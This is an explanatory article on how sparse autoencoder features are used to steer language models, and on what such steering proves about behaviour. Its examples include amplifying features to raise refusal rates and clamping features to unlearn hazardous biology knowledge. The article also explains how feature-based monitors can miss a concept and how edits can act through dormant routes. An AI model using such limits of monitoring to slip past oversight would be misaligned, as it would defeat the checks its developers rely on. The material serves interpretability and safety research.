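# What steering sparse features can and cannot guarantee about a language model's behaviour

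## Sparse features and how they are used to steer a model

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites that activity, which people cannot read directly, as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is a feature, and people can often name it by looking at the texts that activate it. In one commercial model, researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and another for errors in computer code.

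Steering means changing the value of a feature while the model is running. The output often changes in a way that fits the feature's name. People who work on AI safety took an interest in steering because it requires no retraining and acts on something with a label. The literature is already large. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies. It is less clear how much control a named feature gives, and the answer depends on some details of how sparse autoencoders work.

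### Activations and the running sum

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It passes each token through a stack of layers, and at each layer it holds a list of numbers for that token, called the activation and written h. Anthropic's research post *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares activations to neural activity in the human brain and notes that both are difficult to understand.

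In a transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, each layer reads from a running sum and adds its output back to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this sum the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel. It does no computing itself, and whatever one layer writes there stays until another layer deletes it. The sum is a list of hundreds of numbers in small models and can reach tens of thousands in large ones. Editing it at one layer changes the input to every later layer.

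In theory, there is no reason for each number in the list to stand for something, because layers read and write the sum by linear operations. One could rotate the whole space, rotate every layer's matrices to match, and get a model with the same behaviour but different coordinates. In practice, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that some coordinates do stand out. They tentatively attributed this to Adam, a standard training algorithm that rescales each dimension separately. Their result does not show that each coordinate represents a concept of its own.

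### Why a neuron is seldom a concept

Neurons, the individual units inside a layer, are the other obvious candidates. Some neurons do have a clear meaning, but others respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Its value reveals little about what the model is processing, and switching it off risks disturbing the model's handling of all four.

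The usual explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated in very small networks trained on synthetic data. A network can benefit from representing more concepts than it has neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that the pigeonhole principle alone then prevents each concept from having its own neuron.

That paper's illustration represents three colours in only two dimensions. Suppose red, green and blue are arrows of length 1 in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another, and we measure the amount of each colour in a point by projecting the point onto that colour's arrow. Pure red then gives readings of 1 for red and −½ for green and blue. Counting negative readings as zero gives the correct readings of 1, 0 and 0. But red and green together give readings of ½ each, when both should be 1. The scheme works as long as the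 colours rarely occur together.

Most concepts are absent from most texts, so a language model can tolerate occasional interference between concepts whose directions overlap. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the architecture fixes the neurons' coordinate axes while training determines the concepts' directions, so a concept's direction need not align with any one neuron. It also suggests that rare concepts are natural candidates for overlapping directions, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need directions with less overlap.

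Even without superposition, training can favour neurons that respond to more than one context. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a single on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, each followed by a different token. If the neuron switches on for only one context, the model predicts that token with certainty and otherwise gives the other three equal probability, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it switches on for two contexts, the model always chooses between two equally likely tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.7. Partly for this reason, they stopped trying to train models with neurons that each represent one concept and instead extracted the concepts after training. Neurons remain one of the alternatives to sparse features that researchers use.

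### How a sparse autoencoder encodes and decodes

An SAE looks for directions, each of which may involve many neurons or coordinates. Its encoder reads the activation and returns a value for every feature:

z = ReLU(Wh + c)

Each row of the matrix W is a set of weights that reads one feature from h. The vector c holds a constant offset for each feature, and ReLU turns negative results into zero. The decoder then writes an approximation to the activation:

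ĥ = b + Dz

Each column of D is the direction that one feature adds to the reconstruction ĥ, and b is a fixed offset. The reconstruction is therefore b plus a weighted sum of these directions, with nearly all of the weights at zero.

The dictionary usually has far more entries than h has coordinates, and this creates a difficulty, because there are then endlessly many ways to write the same h as a sum of directions. As Bricken and colleagues explain, the problem becomes solvable only if one asks for a sparse answer, with few values above zero. Training therefore minimises two quantities together, averaged over a very large sample of activations:

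‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second penalizes feature activity, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the SAE could reconstruct the activation well by using a great many features at once, and the reconstruction would be no easier to interpret than the original.

This penalty has several versions. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, multiplied each zᵢ by the length of its column in D, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the values and lengthening the columns, without changing the SAE's output. Penalising size also makes features that should be active weaker than they should be. Some later designs limit the number of active features instead. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse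 Autoencoders*, used an SAE with 24,576 features for Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. It keeps the 32 strongest features for each token and sets the rest to zero. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, gave each feature a learned threshold for Alibaba's Qwen3 models and penalised the number of features above their thresholds.

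These objectives all reward an SAE for reconstructing activations from few features, and none of them measures how the activations affect the model's behaviour. Bricken and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the effects on the output can then serve as an independent check on the features. However, it also means a feature can be useful for reconstructing activations but work poorly for steering the model.

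### The reconstruction error and the edit that keeps it

The copy is never exact. The reconstruction error is the part of the activation that the features do not account for:

e = h − ĥ

The reconstruction error e can be large. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized model, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% in e.

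To steer, one runs the model as far as the chosen layer, encodes h into z, changes some of the values to get z', and decodes the result. The standard edit then adds the error back before the remaining layers run:

h' = b + Dz' + e = h + D(z' − z)

The second form follows because b + Dz + e equals h. The edit moves the activation along the directions of the edited features, by the amount each feature was changed, and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

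The alternative is to pass on only b + Dz'. This equals h + D(z' − z) − e, so it makes the intended change but also removes e, the part of h that the dictionary missed. If a model steered this way starts to get arithmetic wrong, the cause may be the change to the feature or the loss of something in e that the arithmetic depended on, and nobody can tell which from the result alone.

The two edits give different results even when no feature is changed. With z' = z, the standard edit returns h itself, while the alternative returns the reconstruction ĥ, so any loss of performance comes from reconstruction error. He et al. measured this loss in a small Qwen3 model by replacing its activations with reconstructions, one layer at a time. On the running sum, performance stayed high in the first two layers, fell markedly in the next few, and recovered somewhat in deeper layers. The SAEs explained much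 of the variance in almost every layer, which doesn't guarantee that the model will perform well on the reconstructions. O'Brien et al. treat the error term as optional in their general description of steering, but they add it back in their main experiments.

Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that even when the edit keeps e, h' may lie outside the range of activations that the model produces by itself.

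A three-number activation is enough to show the procedure. Let h = (3, 1, 0.5), and let the dictionary have two features and no offsets. Feature 1 reads and writes the first coordinate, and feature 2 does the same for the second. Then z = (3, 1), the reconstruction is ĥ = (3, 1, 0), and the error is e = (0, 0, 0.5). Now clamp feature 1 to zero, which means holding it there whatever the input. The new values are z' = (0, 1), the decoded change D(z' − z) is (−3, 0, 0), and

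h' = (0, 1, 0.5)

The edit leaves the reconstruction error, the 0.5 in the third coordinate, unchanged. If the edit had dropped the error, the result would have been (0, 1, 0), and anything later layers do with the third coordinate would have changed too. Keeping the error isolates the effect of the edit, but it also keeps a part of the activation that no feature controls and that can influence the model's behaviour.

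Unlike this one, real dictionaries have more directions than the activation space has dimensions, so the directions overlap. Pushing an activation along one direction therefore also changes the values the encoder would compute for features whose directions overlap with it.

### Amplifying, ablating and clamping below zero

Clamping a feature above its usual value amplifies it. In the example, clamping feature 1 to 30 gives h' = (30, 1, 0.5). Templeton and colleagues state their clamp values as multiples of the highest value that the feature reached on the SAE's training data, and mostly use multiples between −10 and 10. They usually had to clamp features outside the observed range to get an interesting effect. They guess that this is because related features are normally active together, whereas they were changing only one. At 100 times the maximum, the model typically produced nonsense,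 such as one token repeated indefinitely. O'Brien and colleagues give their clamp values as plain feature values, so a clamp of 10 in their work is not equivalent to a clamp of 10 in Templeton and colleagues' work.

Clamping a feature to zero, known as zero ablation, removes the feature's contribution and has no effect where the feature was already inactive. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against treating an inactive feature as proof that the information is missing. SAEs often split one concept across several features, so other features may still represent it.

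Clamping a feature to a negative value goes beyond removing it, because the decoder then adds the opposite of the feature's direction to the activation. The encoder never returns a value below zero, so no input could have given the feature such a value. With feature 1 at −3, the example gives h' = (−3, 1, 0.5), which is twice as far from the original as ablation and on the other side of zero. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) found zero ablation ineffective and had to use negative values. They applied the negative value only on tokens where the feature was active, while Templeton and colleagues clamp at every token.

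Templeton and colleagues steered the code-error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet in both directions. When they clamped it to 3 times its maximum on a correct program, the model predicted an error message. When they clamped it to −5 times its maximum on a program with a misspelt variable, the model predicted the output the program would have given without the mistake.

### The Golden Gate Bridge and the hope of control

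In 2023, Bricken and colleagues listed predictable changes to a network's behaviour among the things a good dictionary would make possible. The idea became famous in May 2024 through Templeton and colleagues' work on a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature's strongest activations were nearly all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in pictures. When the researchers clamped the feature to 10 times its maximum activation, the model began to identify itself as the bridge.

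Anthropic put a version of this model online for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the model would tell a user who asked how to spend $10 to drive across the bridge and pay the toll, and would answer a request for a love story with a tale about a car longing to cross the bridge in the fog. Anthropic said it had not told the model to play a part or retrained it, and called the edit "a precise, surgical change". It also said the same techniques could adjust features related to dangerous code, criminal activity or deception.

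Templeton and colleagues were more cautious, warning against inferring too much from preliminary results. Still, they suggested that future research might support the claim that setting the right features could give "high assurance" that Claude will not help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. That claim goes well beyond the bridge demonstration, which made the model bring up a topic where it did not belong. High assurance would require keeping a topic out of the model's answers whatever the user types.

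A fitting name also does not establish what a feature does. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that both seem to represent "green" and are active on the same token when a model reads a question about the colour of grass. Inhibiting one changed the answer to "red", while inhibiting the other left the answer unchanged. Further checks connected the second feature with the numerical colour codes that programmers use.

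Much of the evidence on how far this control reaches comes from two test cases, refusal and unlearning. Safety-trained models are trained to refuse harmful requests, and O'Brien et al. and He et al. both amplified features to make models refuse more. Unlearning means making a model unable to use some knowledge, such as knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon. Farrell et al. tried to do this by clamping biology features in two small Gemma models from Google.

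In both cases a developer can set the chosen feature to any value and confirm, on every token, that it has stayed there. But the developer's aim is to change the model's behaviour, and confirming the feature's value leaves open whether the model behaves as intended.

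## When a feature is a causal handle

A feature, or a set of features, is a causal handle on a behaviour if intervening on it changes the behaviour. The change may be small, may appear only on some prompts, and may be unrelated to the feature's label. Showing that a feature is a handle requires changing it and observing the result. A feature that is active whenever a model refuses a request is not necessarily a handle on refusal, because something earlier in the model may cause both the activation and the refusal.

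### Correlation, intervention and counterfactual claims

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims about a model's internals by the three rungs of computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder: correlation, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence for a claim on one rung does not support a claim on the next. The paper's running example is refusal.

Suppose a researcher records a model's activations at one layer on many prompts and finds that they predict which prompts the model refuses. This correlation shows that refusal can be decoded from the layer, but not that the layer computes it. An earlier layer might detect that a request mentions weapons and separately cause both the activations and the refusal. Most feature labels rest on this kind of evidence, since a label usually describes the texts on which the feature is active.

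To test an interventional claim, the researcher replaces h with a chosen value h̃, lets the rest of the model run, and compares p(y | do(h := h̃)) with p(y). The "do" means that the researcher set the value instead of observing it. If the refusal rate changes, then intervening at this layer affects refusal under the conditions tested. Joshi and colleagues say explicitly that this result does not identify *the* refusal mechanism or show that the effect will carry over to new jailbreaks, prompts written to get around safety training.

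A counterfactual claim concerns a single run of the model on one prompt. For example, after the model complies with a harmful request, we might claim that a particular change to the activation would have made it refuse. Extending that claim to other prompts requires a further theory of how the model works.

Average results can hide what happened to individual prompts. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 harmful prompts, and a developer raises that to 75 by amplifying a feature. The model may have switched to refusing 15 prompts and treated the rest as before. Or it may now refuse all 40 prompts it used to answer, but answer 25 it used to refuse. Both cases give the same average, but the second would worry the developer much more.

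Researchers can check some counterfactuals about a language model directly by rerunning the same prompt with the edit and the same random seed. Joshi and colleagues, however, regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, because such claims concern interventions that nobody has observed.

Calling a feature a causal handle means that intervening on it changes the model's behaviour. We can't infer from this how the model produces that behaviour without intervention. Lamsiyah and colleagues give an example from a 2024 paper by Makelov and colleagues, in which an edit moved the activation along a direction with two components. One component tracked the concept but had no connection to the output. The other could affect the output but was normally inactive. The edit passed a signal from the first to the second, which changed the model's answer through a route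 the model had not been using. This may not matter to someone who only wants to steer the model, but it matters for monitoring, because the feature may be inactive when the model produces the behaviour in its usual way.

### Features that detect and features that steer

Saying that steering a feature does what its label says is a stronger claim than saying the feature has a clear label. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, explain one reason a clearly labelled feature may not steer the model as its label suggests. They distinguish input features, which mainly respond to patterns in the input, from output features, which mainly push the model towards certain words, and they score every feature on both roles.

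Both scores start from the logit lens. A language model's last step turns the final activation into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies that step directly to a feature's decoder direction to show which tokens the direction would favour if no later layer altered it. Arad and colleagues list the top 20 tokens for each feature. To compute the input score, they take texts that activate the feature strongly and find the token in each text where the feature is strongest. The score is the share of these tokens that are on the list.

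For the output score, they run the model on a neutral opening, "In my experience," with the feature strongly amplified. They find the listed token that now ranks highest among the model's predictions and compute

P = (1 − r/|V|) · p

where r is that token's rank, p is its probability and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is P with the feature amplified minus P without it.

One feature in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model activates on the word "primary". It has an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Moderate amplification had no visible effect, and strong amplification made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". A feature in layer 22, whose top tokens are "hair" and its variants, has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it by the right amount produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

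Few features have both a high input score and a high output score. Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, this pattern was reversed, and in the layers between, both scores were low. A developer who searches early layers for a clearly labelled feature is therefore likely to find one that detects a concept in the input but has little effect on the output.

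Filtering out features with low output scores improved steering. The first measure of success counts how many listed tokens appear in a 20-token continuation. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 over all features, and 1.1 to 1.4 over features with an output score of at least 0.9. Filtering out the same number of features at random made no significant difference. Some of this gain is built in, though, because the output score and the measure of success use the same list of tokens. A feature that makes those tokens likely after one neutral prompt will probably do so after others.

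*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) provides a more independent test, a benchmark for comparing steering methods. The model answers ordinary instructions while the method steers it to include a given concept. Another language model then grades each answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it includes the concept, whether it addresses the instruction, and whether it is fluent. The score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so it is zero if any grade is zero.

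On this benchmark, Arad and colleagues raised the average score of SAE steering by keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1. In the larger Gemma model, the average rose from 0.29 to 0.55 at layer 20 and from 0.39 to 0.47 at layer 31, which are increases by factors of about 1.9 and 1.2. Their headline figure of a two- to threefold improvement instead compares the filtered scores with the 0.19 and 0.14 that Wu and colleagues had reported for SAEs. The unfiltered runs by Arad and colleagues already beat those scores, so something in the set-up other than selection accounts for part of the improvement. The results show that a developer can tell in advance which features are likely to steer well, but the filtered averages cover only the features that passed, and a given concept may have no such feature.

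### Whether more interpretable features steer better

If clear labels are a good guide to steering, the SAEs with the most interpretable features should steer best. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* by training 90 SAEs, which covered three language models with between 2 and 9 billion parameters, five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity, from about 50 to about 820 active features per token.

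To measure interpretability, they had a language model write a description of a feature from example texts and then use it to predict which unseen texts would activate the feature. To measure steering, they ran the AxBench procedure on 100 labelled features from each SAE. For each of the 4,005 pairs of SAEs, they then checked whether the SAE with the higher interpretability score also had the higher steering score. Kendall's coefficient summarises the result. It is 1 if the two scores rank every pair in the same order, −1 if they rank every pair in opposite orders, and 0 if the two cases are equally common.

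The coefficient was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The coefficient was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs and −0.22 among those with about 520 active features, although the interval for the second includes zero. When the researchers compared only SAEs of similar sparsity, the average coefficient fell to 0.17, so part of the overall link may exist because sparsity affects both scores.

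Each data point in this analysis is a whole SAE, so the analysis does not show whether, within one SAE, the features with the clearest labels steer best. The interpretability score is also imperfect. Joshi and colleagues note that automatic scores of this type can be high even on random structure.

Wang and colleagues then selected features by how much amplifying them changes the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. This method doesn't use the features' labels, and it raised steering scores by an average of 52.52% over selection by output score, an earlier test of features' effects. Among the selected features, the correlation between interpretability and steering was about zero. This does not prove that interpretability is irrelevant to strong features, because selection leaves less variation in steering scores, which can weaken a correlation by itself.

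Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) report contrary evidence in *Steering LLMs?*. They suspected the labels were at fault, because a language model writes most published labels by looking at examples. They instead labelled features using posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". For each feature and tag, they measured how well the feature's activity across a post predicted the tag, and kept the 50 best pairs. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, features chosen this way steered much better than randomly chosen ones.

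The method also included a minimum output score, but dropping this requirement lowered performance only modestly. So labels based on input data alone predicted how the features would affect the output. The chosen features beat random ones even when the comparison used their original published labels, so the method had found better features as well as better labels.

This is compatible with the weak link across 90 SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches, and only tags that appeared on at least 50 posts, which favours popular topics. A few features with very well-supported labels may steer as labelled even if interpretability is a poor guide for the average feature. The two studies do disagree about sparsity, which Jørgensen and Hansen found made little difference.

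The features most strongly associated with a behaviour statistically are not always the best ones to steer. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that selecting them was suboptimal across several steering methods and tasks. In the same paper, features tended to steer about equally well if they were similar to the direction that a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, had learned for the behaviour. One likely reason is that SAEs split a concept across several features, so the top-ranked feature captures only part of it.

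### Features that match a concept but never respond to it

A feature can also point in exactly the right direction even though removing it has no effect. Showing this requires knowing which concepts a network really uses, and nobody knows that for a language model. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) therefore used a tiny synthetic network that compresses 32 known concepts into eight numbers and then rebuilds them. The network dropped the ten least important concepts and represented the other 22 well.

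Bal trained SAEs with 128 features on the eight numbers. For each of the 22 concepts, Bal found the SAE feature whose decoder direction was closest by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Researchers usually ignore the sign and count a concept as recovered if the similarity is high enough, here at least 0.9. Bal then presented each concept by itself and checked whether the matching feature activated.

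In a deliberately poor SAE, zero-ablating 17 of the 22 matching features (77%) never had an effect. In a well-trained SAE, the same was true of 2 of 22 (9%). Bal calls such features causally inert.

The paper's abstract presents the 77% as a share of features that had passed the recovery test, but most of the 17 features had not. The poor SAE recovered only about a tenth of the concepts by that test. When Bal repeated the experiment with a fully reproducible training procedure, 3 of the 18 recovered concepts in the poor SAE had inert features, as did 2 of 22 in the good one, the same as before. These later numbers are a better guide to how often a feature with the correct direction is inert, although they come from one training run on a very small network.

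Most matches in the good SAE did work. For the median recovered concept, zero ablation lowered that concept's output by 134 times the average change in the other concepts' outputs. The two failures were among the closest matches, with similarities above 0.999, and superposition explains them. The network had stored two concepts in opposite directions, d and −d, and the SAE learned one feature for both, with direction d. The concept at d gives this feature a positive value, but the concept at −d gives it a negative value, which the encoder turns into zero. Because the test ignores the sign, it counts both concepts as recovered by this feature.

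Clamping such a feature below zero can still steer the model, because it adds −d to the activation, and −d is the direction of the second concept. In the good SAE, this raised the missing concept's output 310 times as much as it moved the others in one case, and 203 times in the other. Whether a feature is a causal handle therefore depends on the intervention. Here, zero ablation has no effect on a concept that negative clamping controls very well. A monitor that waits for the feature to become active would never detect the concept.

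Bal also tried the method on a published SAE for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, using 83 concepts with example prompts for each. Even with the matching threshold lowered to 0.5, only seven concepts had a matching feature, and one of those seven features was inert. Seven is too small a sample to estimate how often matching features are inert in real models. One SAE feature was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law.

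### Why the same edit has different effects in different contexts

A feature that is active and matters to the output may still affect it differently from one prompt to the next. Removing the feature always moves the activation in the same direction at the edited layer, but later layers combine the edited activation nonlinearly with everything else in the prompt.

Suppose a feature adds 3 to the input of two later neurons, one of which promotes the word "apple" and the other "car". Each neuron adds up its inputs and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. In one prompt, the rest of the model contributes 0 to the apple neuron and −5 to the car neuron. Removing the feature lowers the apple neuron's output from 3 to 0, while the car neuron stays at 0. In another prompt, these contributions are swapped, and removing the feature lowers only the car neuron's output.

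Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured how common this is in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They studied three SAEs at layer 12, each with about 65,000 features. They removed each chosen feature in up to 64 contexts where it was active and recorded the change in every token's logit. They used the SAE's reconstruction in the runs both with and without the feature, so reconstruction error could not account for the difference. Then they tested whether the changes pointed in one direction, lay within a few dimensions, or followed some other simple pattern.

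Some of the features helped the model recall which country a city is in. Across the three SAEs, 10,632 of these had enough data to test, and only 25 had a single fixed direction of effect. About 19% had effects that varied within, or nearly within, a small number of dimensions. For more than half, no pattern met the researchers' criteria.

The other features were active almost every time the model carried out a particular operation, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, applying a made-up rule or translating. Of 239 such features, three had a fixed direction. Yet they clearly affected the model's performance. In one SAE, removing nine of the 239 together cut accuracy on a word-classification task from 100% to 18%, while removing nine other features with similar activity left it at about 94% on average.

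These results make sense if a feature helps to perform an operation. A feature that supports copying should promote "apple" when the word to copy is "apple", and "car" when it is "car". So amplifying it is unlikely to push the model towards any particular answer, even if its label is clear.

Hoang and colleagues studied only one layer of one small model, and they removed features instead of amplifying them. They also tested all the logits together, so they might find no fixed direction for a feature that reliably raises the logits of the few tokens a developer cares about, if its effects on the rest of the vocabulary vary from prompt to prompt.

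### How SAE steering compares with simpler methods

Developers can also change a model's behaviour in other ways, the simplest of which is to ask for the change in a prompt. AxBench, by Wu and colleagues, compared SAE steering with several of these alternatives on lists of 500 concepts. The concepts came from the labels of published SAEs, so each had a feature that supposedly matched it.

For prompting, a second language model wrote an instruction telling the first to include the concept. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning, trains a small set of additional weights on examples. Difference-in-means steering also needs examples but requires no training. It averages the activations on texts with the concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and adds the resulting direction to the activation while the model runs.

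The table gives scores out of 2 for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The first four rows are from Wu and colleagues, and the last two are from Arad and colleagues.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE feature chosen by label | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
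| SAE features with output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Wu and colleagues concluded that SAEs were not competitive. They also tried choosing the feature that best detected each concept in labelled examples. The scores were 0.186 and 0.143, almost the same as before. We would expect this if many good detectors are input features.

Later work has narrowed the gap but not closed it. Features with high output scores come close to LoRA at layer 20 and outperform difference in means at both layers, but they score only about half as high as prompting. The features that Jørgensen and Hansen labelled from Stack Exchange tags performed about as well as LoRA on several topics but still trailed prompting. They tuned the strength separately for each feature and took their LoRA score from Wu and colleagues, who had tested other concepts. Prompting also scored higher on their simpler labels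 than it had in the original benchmark. They note that prompting is hard to match because developers train these models to follow instructions, and they describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model.

*CLaS-Bench* (Gurgurov et al., 2026), a newer benchmark, found a large gap on a different task, steering a model to answer in a chosen language. The researchers asked Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 70 questions in each of 32 languages. The score is again a harmonic mean, here of the share of answers in the target language and the relevance of the answers. Difference-in-means steering scored 84.5 out of 100 when applied to the ordinary activations and 42.3 when applied to SAE features. Steering individual neurons scored 80.1, and prompting scored 67.7.

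Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that the gap between 84.5 and 42.3 can't be attributed to the SAE itself, because the two set-ups differ in other ways. SAEs were available for only five of the model's layers, and the final comparison used layer 25 for the SAE and layer 20 for the ordinary activations. The SAE's training data may also have covered some languages poorly. With the SAE, Chinese scored 85.4 and Japanese only 10.0.

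The strength of the edit is another problem. The text of *CLaS-Bench* says that SAE steering worked best at a strength of 15, but the table of final settings lists 5, the same as for ordinary activations. Even at the same setting, the two methods need not move h equally far. On ordinary activations, a strength of 5 moves h by a distance of exactly 5. With the SAE, the edit has length 5 in the space of feature values, and how far h moves after decoding depends on how the features' directions overlap. Most of the SAE's shortfall came from answers in the wrong language. With the SAE, 30% of answers were in the target language, compared with 84% without it, while relevance differed much less. Either an edit that was too weak or one in a poor direction would produce this pattern.

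Gurgurov and colleagues suggest reconstruction error as a possible cause. That is hard to reconcile with their formula for the edit, which adds the error back.

The comparison also provides little evidence about named features, because the SAE version shifts every feature whose average value differs between the two languages. *CLaS-Bench* describes earlier work in which Chou and colleagues (2025) changed a single SAE feature in a model's middle or later layers. This switched the model's output to the target language with up to 90% success, while largely preserving the meaning.

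## What amplifying and removing a feature each prove

Benchmarks such as AxBench measure how well an edit steers a model, but not what a successful edit reveals about how the model works. Researchers mostly infer that from two tests. They amplify a feature to see whether a behaviour appears, or remove it to see whether the behaviour stops.

Amplifying a feature tests whether it is sufficient for a behaviour, meaning that turning the feature up brings the behaviour about. Removing the feature tests whether it is necessary, meaning that the behaviour fails to occur without it. Both properties are defined for a stated setting, which includes the prompt, the clamp value and whatever else is active in the model. Lamsiyah and colleagues say that both hold only relative to the interventions and contexts that researchers have tested.

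### When either of two causes is enough

Suppose a model refuses a request if feature A, for weapons, or feature B, for crime, is active.

| Request | A (weapons) | B (crime) | Model refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan an armed robbery | on | on | yes |
| Explain how a rifle works | on | off | yes |
| Help with tax fraud | off | on | yes |
| Suggest a soup recipe | off | off | no |

On the soup request, turning A on makes the model refuse, so A is sufficient there. On the robbery request, clamping A to zero doesn't stop the refusal, because B is still active, so A is not necessary there. On the rifle request, the same clamp stops the refusal, so A is necessary there. The rule connecting A to refusal is the same in every row, and the results differ only because B is active in some rows and not in others.

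If the rule is "A or B", stopping the refusal on the robbery request requires removing both features. A later section covers features that are only jointly necessary. If the rule were "A and B" instead, the results would be reversed. Amplifying A on the soup request would do nothing, while removing A from the robbery request would stop the refusal. A researcher who runs only one of the tests can therefore miss a real cause.

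Philosophers of causation call the robbery case overdetermination. In the usual example, two marksmen fire at the same moment and either bullet alone would have killed the victim. The victim would still have died if only one of them had fired, so asking "would it have happened anyway?" about each shot seems to clear both marksmen. In a related case, called pre-emption, the second marksman holds fire and will shoot only if the first misses. The victim would still have died without the first shot, although the first marksman clearly caused the death.

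### How an edit can work through a dormant route

A successful amplification shows that setting the feature produced the behaviour. It supports the conclusion that the model normally uses this feature to produce the behaviour only if two further premises hold. The feature must take similar values when the model produces the behaviour by itself, and the edit must reach the output by the route that the model uses in unedited runs.

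Recording the feature on ordinary prompts can support the premise about values. The premise about the route is harder to check. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that it can fail even when the recorded values look right and the edit works.

They studied activation patching, which copies part of an activation from one run of the model into another. The researcher runs the model on prompt A and saves the activation h_A. Then the researcher runs it on prompt B and replaces only the part of h_B that lies along a chosen direction v, which has length 1:

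h_B′ = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B) v

Here v·h is the amount of v in h. The edit resembles steering with a feature that reads and writes the same direction, except that the new value comes from another prompt.

The direction v causes problems when it combines a disconnected part, which differs between the prompts but doesn't affect anything later in the model, with a dormant part, which is the same on both prompts but could change the output.

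Lamsiyah and colleagues give an example with three coordinates. Let h_A = (2, 0, 1) on prompt A and h_B = (0, 0, 0) on prompt B, and let the rest of the model compute h₂ + h₃. The output is 1 on prompt A and 0 on prompt B. The first coordinate is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third causes the whole difference in output.

Now patch from A into B along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The amount of v is √2 in h_A and 0 in h_B, so the patch adds √2 · v, which is (1, 1, 0). The output becomes 1, exactly as on prompt A, although the third coordinate has not moved. Patching each coordinate separately shows what happened:

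| Part copied from A into B | Patched activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| First coordinate | (2, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Second coordinate | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Third coordinate | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |

The patch along v reads a difference from the first coordinate and adds half of it to the second, which creates a route to the output that the model does not otherwise use.

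The removal test would not have revealed the mistake either. Removing the v component from h_A leaves (1, −1, 1) and lowers the output from 1 to 0. So v appears to be both sufficient and necessary for the output, and its value also differs between the prompts in the expected way. An SAE feature that read and wrote this direction would have the same properties. Lamsiyah and colleagues offer this as an illustration and do not claim that trained SAEs generally have this flaw.

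### The same pattern in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, a standard test in research on how language models work. The model has to finish a sentence such as "After Anna and Paul arrived at the party, Paul handed a present to". The right answer is Anna, the name that appears only once.

Kevin Wang and colleagues had already traced how the model does this. It relies mainly on attention heads, components that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. Some heads in layers 7 and 8 detect the repeated name and add a signal to the running sum that indicates whether that name came first or second. Heads in later layers, called name movers, use this signal to find the other name and copy it to the output.

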